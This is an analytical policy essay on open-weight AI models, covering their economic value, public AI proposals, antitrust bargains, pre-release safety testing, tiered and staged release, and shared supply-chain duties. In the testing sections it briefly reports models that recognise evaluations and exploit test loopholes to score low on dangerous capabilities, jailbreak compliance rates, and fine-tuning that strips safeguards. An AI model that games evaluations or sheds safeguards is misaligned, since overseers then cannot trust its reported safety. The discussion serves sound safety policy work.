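The signatories would tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but harder to defend for weights, because people all over the world may have copies by the time someone demonstrates the harm. Regulators could still act before the next, stronger model appears. The rule therefore works best if models improve in small steps and the first harms are mild, and the signatories give no reason in their letter to expect either.

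The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, puts more weight on liberty. It thinks the greater danger at present is that the government will favour one way of developing AI over another. People who can run and change their own models depend less on any central authority, so a government can't interfere as easily with their access to information. Cato acknowledges valid worries about cyberattacks and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but it wants policymakers to treat these as worries about AI in general. It also thinks rules against open models would make American developers less competitive abroad.

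A rule that treats all models alike might not be neutral in practice. Suppose a law required every developer to show that its model wouldn't help people make weapons. This would be much harder for the developer of an open model, who could point only to safeguards inside the weights, which users might remove, while the owner of a closed model could point to its filters and its power to close accounts. Cato would presumably call this favouritism, while a supporter of the law would say that the models differ in how much control anyone has over them.

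### What open models are worth

The economists Nagle and Yue (2025) give the most detailed estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models and handles slightly under 1% of the market for running language models. Companies in this market charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

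Closed models processed 80% of the tokens on average and took over 95% of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Their lead on standard tests was only about 10%, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who had used a closed model when a cheaper open model scored better on the tests. If the closed model cost $6 per million tokens and the open one cost $1, Nagle and Yue would count $5 per million tokens as a missed saving. On OpenRouter, these missed savings came to between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of what customers spent there.

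To estimate the figure for the whole market, they assumed that other customers missed savings at a similar rate. Missed savings of about 70% on total spending of $35.1 billion come to $24.8 billion a year. Other assumptions gave results between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

The main estimate, which MIT Sloan rounds to $25 billion a year, is money that customers could have saved but didn't, though readers could easily mistake it for the value that open models already provide. Nagle and Yue also calculated how much existing users of open models would lose if they moved to closed ones. By this measure, open models were worth only $350 million to $1.23 billion.

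Both figures leave things out. A customer may have good reasons to pay more that test scores don't capture, such as the cost of switching or distrust of a foreign developer. A hospital that pays extra for a supplier it trusts gets something for the money, so part of its "missed saving" isn't a loss. Lower prices also take money from sellers, so saving customers $24.8 billion wouldn't make society richer by that amount.

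However, the estimates exclude models that people run on their own computers, fine-tuned models, and whatever other developers learn from a release. Nagle and Yue think these benefits may be larger than the ones they measured. Nagle has an interest to declare, since he is affiliated with the Linux Foundation. The foundation was one of the letter's first signatories and published his summary of the findings, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*.

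Good open models already existed in 2025, but most customers on OpenRouter chose closed models instead, which suggests that a shortage of open models is not the main problem. Publishing more would have done little for those customers unless their reasons for choosing closed models had also changed.

The 80% share for closed models is now out of date. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that open models processed 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of mid-2026, counting only the models that the platform lists by name. Open models therefore probably save their users considerably more now than Nagle and Yue's lower figure.

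Downloads are a rougher guide to how much a model is used, because an automated system may fetch the same model hundreds of times, while a hospital may download one once and use it for years. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%.

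Researchers benefit in ways that prices don't measure. The nonprofit EleutherAI made its Pythia models for studying how language models develop during training, and people were downloading them about 900,000 times a month in May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues. American national laboratories use another EleutherAI model, GPT-NeoX. An ordinary closed service, even a free one, doesn't let scientists see what happens inside a model as it learns.

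### Public AI

Tan and colleagues doubt that the market will keep supplying open models on good terms. They point out that wealthy private companies trained all the strongest and most popular ones. In May 2025 Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads a month, while OLMo 2-7B, a similar-sized model from the nonprofit institute Ai2, had 29,000. If companies like Meta changed their plans, the nonprofit developers could not easily replace them.

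Their alternative is "public AI". With government funding, universities, national laboratories, public utilities and other publicly accountable institutions would help train, run and maintain open models. Companies could still take part, but governments would encourage or require them to make commitments on openness and safety.

The first reason is computing power. Training a model is a large one-time expense, but running it costs money for as long as anyone uses it. Grants sometimes pay for training but rarely for running. Tan and colleagues name the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States as one of the few exceptions. It runs open-weight models on shared machines, so researchers can examine and change what happens inside the models without buying their own equipment.

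Open models are also harder to maintain. A company that hosts its own model can fix faults, connect the model to new tools, and learn from its customers' questions and ratings. When thousands of organisations run separate copies of an open model, each keeps what it learns, so nobody can combine the data to train a better version. A public service could collect this data, but users would lose some of the privacy that makes people want to run models themselves, so they would need a way to opt out.

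Tan and colleagues also want public oversight. Someone who can use a cheap chatbot today has no say in how it works or whether it will be there next year. Laws can forbid a company from doing harm, but they seldom require one to offer a poor school a model it can use. A public institution could have that duty, and voters would have someone to complain to if it failed.

Public bodies can train models, as Sweden and France have shown. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, led the work on GPT-SW3, a model meant to handle Swedish and other Nordic languages better than ChatGPT, which performed poorly in them. These languages have relatively few speakers and so offer companies a small market. (One of the public AI paper's four authors works at AI Sweden.) France's national research centre supported BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer. Keeping a model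 useful after its release is harder, because commercial developers bring out better ones every few months.

Critics say that governments are slow and struggle to hire good engineers, and that the companies they fund can end up steering them. Tan and colleagues reply by citing the internet, the GPS satellites, the Hubble Space Telescope and the European physics laboratory CERN. They also suggest that several countries could build models together, as European countries did with Airbus. These are real successes, but Hubble and CERN had no commercial rivals to keep up with. A public model wouldn't need to lead the field, but if it fell several years behind, few people would want it even for free.

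The economic case is also weaker for computing than for weights, because computing power is rival. A free public service would need rules about who goes first. The argument for subsidising computing therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as fairness to people who can't afford it or the value to everyone of the research they do with it.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, proposes a plan that relies on a legal privilege rather than public money. Its main concern is a shortage of American open models. The ATOM Project, a campaign for more of them, similarly complains that about as many American as Chinese laboratories release good models, but many of the American models are smaller and have stricter licences. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese open models above 20 billion parameters have one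 of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

The Manhattan Institute argues that it matters who built an open model, because some developers take much less care than others. It cites 2025 tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used common tricks for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Openness alone doesn't explain results like these, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did at least as well as every DeepSeek model in tests of how easily an outsider could hijack a model.

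American companies publish open models when it suits them, so a startup that builds on one can't count on a successor. The leading laboratories rarely publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals will distil them. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, so the same laboratories want Congress to give them a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to work together against security threats such as the theft of their models.

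The Manhattan Institute would grant this protection on the condition that laboratories using it release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories could then defend themselves jointly, and everyone else would get a regular supply of American models that many companies could host.

A suitable model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its developer's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of such models may be narrow, and its own evidence suggests that it is. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which found that on cyber tasks the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months in 2025. To compete on those tasks, a laboratory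 would have to publish something close to its latest work, with cyber skills that would worry a risk evaluator.

The evaluator could allow more releases by judging each model on the danger it adds to that from models already available. If a Chinese model can already find a certain kind of software flaw, an American model that does the same adds little danger. But this would make the American standard depend on the least cautious foreign developer.

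The protection from antitrust law could also make it easier for companies to coordinate their prices or delay their releases, since they could lawfully meet to discuss thieves. The government would have to watch those meetings closely to keep a plan meant to increase competition from reducing it.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Congress has begun work on a more modest measure. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in the House on 27 August 2026 (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). On 1 September, a subcommittee approved it and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). To become law, it would still have to pass that committee, the full House and the Senate, and then go to the president.

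The bill would direct the Department of Commerce to find out what keeps people from using American open models, work with the companies that make them, and develop policies to help them compete. The department would also have to assess models from "foreign adversaries" and publish its findings. The assessments would cover the security of users' data, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and whether a model could help someone make weapons, and would compare these models with American ones on cost, use and performance.

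Evans' office doesn't list any requirement for companies to release models, or any fund to train or run them. The bill mostly concerns demand. Nagle and Yue's findings partly support this approach, since customers who distrust or don't know about a good open model might choose it after reading a reliable public comparison. The bill would do less for a laboratory that can't afford to train a model.

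*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses Congress of a double standard for promoting American open models while publicising the dangers of foreign ones. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the tension is real because the public-good argument applies equally to weights from any country. Lawmakers who want to favour American models need a further reason, such as security or national advantage. A fair assessment would put American models through the same tests as foreign ones and publish those results too.

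### Companies that profit from openness

Many of the signatories stand to make money from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, and thousands of small AI builders would need them in many more places than a few giant laboratories would. Meta earns its money from advertising, so, as Hindustan Times points out, undercutting companies that sell models doesn't harm its own business. Together AI and Fireworks AI, which joined later, charge customers for running models that other companies paid to train. Even publicly funded computing would help some of these companies. Tan and colleagues observe that Meta would gain because applications built on a model earn more when the model is cheaper to run.

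OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms, then signed a letter defending distillation. The letter makes an exception for unlawful copying, so OpenAI isn't strictly contradicting itself. But the exception is vague enough that companies that disagree about DeepSeek can sign the same text.

The other side has commercial interests too, so discounting every party with something to sell won't settle the question. Constantin argued that the closed-model companies missing from the launch list had the most to gain from a crackdown, and Hindustan Times says that Anthropic's preferred rules would favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

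Checking each claim separately makes more sense. Independent price records support the claim that open models are cheaper, and buyers benefit from that whatever Nvidia's motives. The letter contains no data to support its claim that openness makes AI safer, and here the signatories' interests are a good reason to ask for some. The letter also doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models closed, so their signatures are weak evidence that the supply of open models will grow.

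### Would public money also pay for harm?

A subsidy for open models could encourage harmful releases along with useful ones. The developer in the earlier example kept its weights private because it expected a net loss of 3 from publishing, although the total benefit of 40 would have outweighed the harm of 20. If the government pays 4 for each release, the developer expects −3 + 4 = 1 and publishes, and society gains 20. The payment doesn't affect society's total, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer.

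Now suppose another developer also expects to lose 3 by publishing, and its model would cause the same harm but bring a total benefit of only 15. With the subsidy, this developer publishes too, and society loses 5. A flat payment can't induce only the first developer to publish, because neither developer counts the benefit to strangers when deciding.

A government could avoid this by paying only for models that pass a test of their likely benefits and harms. The Manhattan Institute's plan includes such a condition, at least for harms. The Nvidia letter attaches none to its request for public computing power. Tan and colleagues fall between the two. They call regulation essential and want companies to make safety commitments, but their proposal doesn't require a model to pass a test before receiving public support.

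However, much of what Tan and colleagues want to fund would add little danger. Once a company has published a model's weights, criminals with enough equipment can use them. A public service that runs the same model for schools can screen requests and close accounts, just as the owner of a closed model can. Using public money to train a stronger model and publish its weights is riskier, because it would help create new capabilities that no government could take back.

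## The case for safety tests before release

A condition on public money affects only the developers who want the money. Some researchers and companies would require a safety test before anyone releases a highly capable model, however the model was funded. They accept most of the Nvidia letter's claims about the benefits of open weights. But they want evidence of safety before release, because a developer can't take the weights back if it discovers a danger after publishing them.

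### Amodei's post

On 27 July 2026, three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business of selling access to closed ones. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models a public good as long as they "don't have dangerous capabilities". His reasons were that they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. His condition fits the everyday meaning of "public good", but economists would apply the term to a dangerous model as well.

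American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought a ban would do nothing about the two dangers that worry him most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army, so it hardly matters which other models Chinese companies publish. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but a ban that applies to legitimate American businesses is unlikely to affect those people.

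He proposed mandatory tests before release to guard against misuse. They would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks open models may be riskier because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them, but he wants tests to determine whether they are.

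Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights increase access and competition. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using readily available materials, while defending against that virus would take years even in the best case. He offered this as a worry and cited no measurements. Testing a model can show how much it would help an attacker, but estimating how quickly vaccines could be developed requires a different kind of study.

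### What a test is worth

The argument for testing first depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone could withdraw it. Suppose a model would bring society a benefit of 15 but has a 10% chance of having a hidden capability that would cause harm of 200. Publishing it at once has an expected value of 15 − 0.1 × 200 = −5. Now suppose a perfectly reliable test costs 2, including the delay. The developer publishes only if the model passes, so the expected value is 0.9 × 15 − 2 = 11.5.

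The table compares this model with two others. One is an open model with only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The other is a closed model whose owner would withdraw it after harm of 10, before it had brought any benefit.

| | Release at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, 10% chance of danger | −5 | 11.5 |
| Open model, 0.1% chance of danger | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| Closed model, 10% chance of danger | 12.5 | 11.5 |

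Testing is well worth doing for the risky open model but not for the one that is almost certainly harmless, which is why less capable models should be exempt. Testing the risky model before release would still be worth 7.8 even if the test missed one dangerous model in five.

The closed model seems to do slightly better without a test, but only because its owner can stop the harm at 10. If the first misuse started an epidemic, closing the attacker's account would not stop it. That is a good reason to test closed models too.

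The numbers are invented, and people who favour free release would put the chance of danger much lower. They would also want evidence of actual harm before restricting anything. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) replies that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe, and that capabilities are growing too quickly to wait for such evidence.

### Tiers of openness

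Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed models with a series of tiers of access. A model's tier would depend on an assessment of its risks. The developer could publish the weights if there was credible evidence that it had dealt with those risks, and would restrict access or withhold the weights if there was a credible threat of misuse.

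One rule for all open models would make little sense, because the models differ so much. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest of these models would burden the smallest needlessly.

Özcan and colleagues also found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish. One company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous, and do so after hardly any evaluation. Meta, for instance, published its most advanced open models at the time without a public assessment under its own safety framework.

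*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in Transformer by the same researchers, reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss, decided it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders had to trust them. If OpenAI had found a serious danger and kept gpt-oss private, the public might soon have had a similar model anyway. Release decisions follow the weakest-effort rule, so a test protects people only if every developer of such a model has to run it.

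Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers build the models, that safety institutes and outside specialists assess them and define the thresholds, and that governments enforce the rules.

### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

The guide from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives more detail on how an assessor might reach a decision. It applies only to open models whose capabilities in risky areas approach or match those of the best models anywhere. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four dimensions:

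- deployment environment: where people will run the model, and under what rules and supervision
- threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself
- enabling capability: what the model can do that a harmful plan would need
- societal resilience: how well a society could withstand the harm and recover from it

Environment, threat source and capability together determine how much danger a release creates, while resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than the society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement based on all four dimensions, and give no formula for it.

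They would set the threshold lower for an open model than for a closed one. The owner of a hosted model can block some attempts at misuse, even if the model could help with them. Once the weights are public, the same capability is more likely to lead to harm.

Releasing a model's weights also lets more people misuse it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks for getting round safeguards, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with about as much money and expertise as the model's developer. A release reaches all four groups at once. Ordinary users don't need much skill, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload an altered copy for anyone to download.

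Assessors need to know the most that a skilled attacker could get out of the weights. They can't learn this by questioning the released model, because its refusals may disappear after fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers fine-tune a copy to help with harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Testers should repeat the test on the affected parts whenever the developer changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

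Amodei also wants tests for alignment. Tse and colleagues do not list loss of human control over AI among the risks that open release makes worse, because they know of no substantial evidence that open release increases it, but they would add it if such evidence appeared.

### One model in three zones

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
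| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for altered copies | Publishes the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Limits access or opens it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release until a new assessment |

Suppose a model is very good at finding security flaws in software. With its safeguards on, it points out the flaws but refuses to write programs that exploit them. If the developer offered it only as a hosted service and watched for suspicious requests, the remaining risk might be acceptable.

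Before publishing the weights, the developer has testers fine-tune a copy so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This copy breaks into a simulated network like a small hospital's. Real hospitals run old software, and software makers need months to fix the flaws that the copy exploits. Nobody could monitor what people did with the published model, and a single criminal team could share an altered copy with thousands of others. The assessors judge that the danger exceeds what society can absorb for now, but that further measures would make it tolerable, so they put the model in the yellow zone.

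The developer keeps the weights and lets vetted security teams use the model on its servers to find software flaws, which the software's makers repair. Six months later, the testers test the altered copy again on a network with the repairs installed, and it fails. The assessors move the model to the green zone, and the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose instead that the altered copy could shut down a national power grid, and that this crossed a red line for cyberattacks. The developer would have to suspend the release. If someone discovered this ability only after publication, the assessors could still move the model to the red zone, but the weights would stay public. Others, such as grid operators and hosting platforms, would then have to limit the harm.

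Resilience is the hardest dimension to apply. Tse and colleagues write that a capability may be acceptable in one society and not in another, but published weights reach every society. A model that does little damage where hospitals install fixes within a week will also be available to attackers where hospitals take a year. If assessors cared equally about both places, they would set the threshold for the less resilient one, and a strong model might stay in the yellow zone for a very long time.

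### Opening access in stages

Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, with checks in between, before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, explains the purpose of each stage in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company calls safe open-weight models public goods, and its condition that they be safe is much like Amodei's.

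Its plan first gives a few trusted organisations access to a hosted model, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before everyone else can use it. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Similarly, people who discover a flaw by hand often tell the software's maker privately, so that it can prepare a repair before the flaw becomes public.

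Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to detect or block attacks, and vetted researchers can examine its internal workings. After that, the public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model. Publishing the weights may be the last step, but Thinking Machines doesn't treat it as inevitable. At each step the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

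Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for the risks it poses, but that each widening of access under the plan also lets in more people who might misuse it. Hosted fine-tuning reduces the risk of misuse because customers can adapt a model while the weights stay with the host. Thinking Machines offers such a service, Tinker, so its advice also suits its business.

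Monitored access may also make a model look safer than it is, because a careful criminal has no reason to reveal a plan to the developer when the weights will be available in a few weeks. Tests on altered copies are still necessary, even if monitoring finds little misuse.

Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations of the Inkling models, including one with harmful and harmless requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release: Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research at behaviour that might escape human control. The company also fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, because it doesn't regard refusals as a lasting safeguard.

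The altered copies were no more useful for making weapons or hacking than existing open models, so Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. In mid-July, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted that the company would release the weights of Inkling-Small only after testing. Neither Inkling model was among the most capable in the world, though, so passing the tests was fairly easy. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models improve, and hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a move to the next stage or what should prevent it.

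### GLM-5.3

Z.AI built GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August 2026, from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. An assessment of GLM-5.2 would have missed most of this ability, which supports the advice to test again after changes in training.

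Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) confirms that the weights were on neither Hugging Face nor ModelScope on 18 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI later released them under the MIT licence, which places very few limits on users.

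These reports agree with the guide that Z.AI's staff helped write, in which Tse and colleagues say that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. But noze quotes this line from the launch announcement: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch". Z.AI had therefore chosen a date before it had all the results. A developer strictly following its own guide would have left the date open, since a bad result should suspend the release.

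Outsiders can't easily tell whether a bad safety result would have changed the release plan. Z.AI's model card includes many coding and hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation. CNA reported in *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* that nobody had independently verified Z.AI's scores when the model launched.

Two weeks was also a short time for defenders. Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The partners could begin repairs in that time, but many organisations take longer than two weeks to install fixes.

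According to CNA, Z.AI also planned to limit its most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Z.AI can enforce this limit on its own servers, but for the published weights it relies on training the model to refuse. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people modify or use the weights.

Even so, Moonshot AI's delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights was an improvement on the release of GLM-5.2. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, completed its assessment on 8 July. It found that the safeguards allowed the model to help develop attacks, but people had already been able to download the weights for three weeks. Moonshot AI left up to 11 days between launching Kimi K3 as a hosted service and the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi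 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released. A gap like this gives outside testers a chance to warn people before the weights are released, even if the testers cannot stop the release.

### How many open models pass through suitable tests

Most developers of open models do less than Z.AI or Thinking Machines. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing evaluation methods mostly suit closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones. It proposes four criteria for what it calls proportional evaluation and uses them to review 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

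Casper and colleagues found similar gaps when they read developers' documentation. Developers may have run some of the missing tests without publishing the results, but a government or customer can't rely on unpublished results. Both reviews therefore support the case for a common requirement, though they don't show that the untested models were dangerous.

### The burden on small developers

A university group can't afford to hire four outside testing organisations and run a study of hostile fine-tuning. If the law required both for every release, many small developers would stop publishing, and the public would lose useful models that posed little danger.

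Amodei's exemption for less capable models would spare most of these developers. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend a simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier and outside audits only for the most capable. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes weighing what each evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. Testers could start with a cheap test, such as a multiple-choice exam on dangerous knowledge. If the model does badly enough, that may be sufficient to rule out increased risk without further testing.

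Screening models with a quick exam first could save a regulator a lot of money. Suppose the regulator wants to check 1,000 models, the exam costs $100 per model, and a full test with hostile fine-tuning costs $50,000 per model. Fully testing every model would cost $50 million. If the exam finds a worrying level of knowledge in only 20 models, examining all 1,000 and fully testing those 20 would cost $1.1 million.

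Safety tests before release have to be able to detect dangerous models. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise when people are testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a model could score low on dangerous capabilities and still be dangerous.

The exemption would also have to depend on what a model can do, not on who made it. A startup with two employees can fine-tune GLM-5.3 into one of the strongest hacking models in the world. Hugging Face already lists three fine-tuned versions of it and 37 compressed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the number of open models makes testing harder, because tests that involve fine-tuning need so much computing power. Even hosting platforms struggle to find the models that break their existing rules.

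### Do tests favour closed models?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks Anthropic wants a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) responded in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true of aviation and medicine, but large companies dominate both, so this response doesn't address the worry about competition.

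Sacks and other critics call that worry regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Rules meant to make AI safer could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible. But it expects that restricting access would favour large companies and that sophisticated attackers would get advanced capabilities anyway.

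Amodei's plan applies to both open and closed models, but a common test would still be harder for open models to pass. Under Tse and colleagues' lower threshold, an open model could fail with the same capabilities that a closed model is allowed to have. To justify this difference, supporters of testing have to argue that open release is riskier.

Safety tests before release have some support from companies that publish open models. Z.AI publishes the weights of its strongest models and helped write the guide that recommends the lower threshold. Thinking Machines, which also publishes its models, opposes releasing weights indiscriminately. Both may hope to shape future rules, but neither would gain from a rule that made open models impossible.

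A fair test would also closely examine closed models' protections. Tse and colleagues concede that customers can sometimes use a hosted fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safeguards, and that the higher threshold for closed models assumes their owners manage them well. If an owner can't show that its filters work, or that its weights would be hard to steal, assessors should hold its model to a threshold closer to the one for open models.

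### Who sets the threshold?

A test can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but people have to decide how much help is too much. Suppose testers find that a model raises a beginner's chance of completing one step towards a biological weapon from 5% to 8%. One panel might accept that increase because many other difficult steps remain, while another might reject it because the possible harm is so great. Tse and colleagues expect such disagreements, since people tolerate different levels of risk.

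At present the developer usually decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI judged gpt-oss under its own framework, without outside oversight, and compared it with other models available at the time. Such a comparison becomes easier to pass each time another developer publishes a strong model. Tse and colleagues warn that several small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looked acceptable on its own. For example, if each of ten releases raised the chance of a serious attack by 4% over the one before, the chance at the end would be 48% higher than at the start. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the threshold for acceptable risk.

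An outside body could set a fixed limit, as Özcan and colleagues want, and refuse to relax it even if a competitor had been careless. But a strict national limit would offer little protection if a developer in another country published an equally dangerous model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

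## The case for dividing responsibility among everyone in the supply chain

Developers can test a model before release, but once they publish the weights, other people decide how to change it, where to offer it and who may use it. Some researchers, companies and officials conclude that these people should have safety duties too, because nobody in the supply chain can manage the risk alone.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities and campaign groups, gave an early statement of this view in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub, a code-sharing site, on who should do what. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) draws on the workshop's results to list 15 measures and the actors best placed to carry out each one.

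The idea has since spread. In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, tell users what security duties they take on when they download a model, and list prohibited uses.

### Why one actor is not enough

Srikumar and colleagues point out that when one company does every job, as the owner of a closed model often does, it is easier to say who is accountable, but outsiders can see little of what the company does. Publishing the weights splits the jobs among many people.

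Safety also depends on what people build around a model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of the Columbia Convening, a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University ran in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 specialists. It treats safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. One of its examples is software that transcribes medical consultations. Researchers found that such tools had added racial remarks, violent language and imaginary treatments to patients' records. The same fault would hardly matter in a tool that captions holiday videos. A developer that doesn't know hospitals are using its model can't test for these errors in medical records, but the company selling the transcription tool can.

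François and colleagues argue that the debate about openness focuses too much on criminals. They think many of today's most pressing risks come from careless use, immature products and well-meaning builders.

Dividing responsibility helps most when a harmful use has to get past several parties' safeguards. If the developer's choice of training data, the hosting platform's checks and the deployer's filter each independently stop half of the harmful uses that reach them, one in eight gets through all three. But a criminal who gets the weights from a friend and runs them at home avoids the platform's checks and the deployer's filter, so half of those uses get through. Similarly, Srikumar and colleagues would use product-safety rules mainly against recklessness, and think deliberate misuse may call for public measures such as security at biology laboratories.

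### What each actor can see and do

**The developer** knows the model best and has most of its influence before release. It chooses the training data, tests altered copies and writes the documentation that everyone else relies on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) rates filtering the training data and giving outside auditors full access to the model among the most important measures, though it describes these ratings as best guesses.

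After release, the developer can't see what people do with their copies, but if it also sells a hosted version, abuse of that version hints at what they may be doing. The developer can also stop offering the download, which slows the model's spread, and release a safer model good enough to make people abandon the old one. It has the most reason to neglect work that benefits only others, such as writing detailed safety instructions for companies that will never be its customers.

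**The fine-tuner** knows what new data went into a derivative and what the derivative is for. It can repeat the safety tests and publish the results. It usually can't inspect the original training data, so it may pass on a flaw it couldn't have found. It can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data did this. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to write better Welsh has little reason to check whether it still refuses to help with fraud. Other fine-tuners remove the safeguards on purpose. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models altered for this purpose, and a duty to test would have little effect on the people who made them.

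The hosting platform can see every model that people upload to it, along with the description and the number of downloads. It can demand information, restrict access or take a model down. If it also runs models for visitors, it can watch for misuse much as a deployer can. It can't track a model after someone downloads it, or remove copies from other sites. Its business depends on hosting many models and making uploads easy, and careful checking costs money and may drive contributors away.

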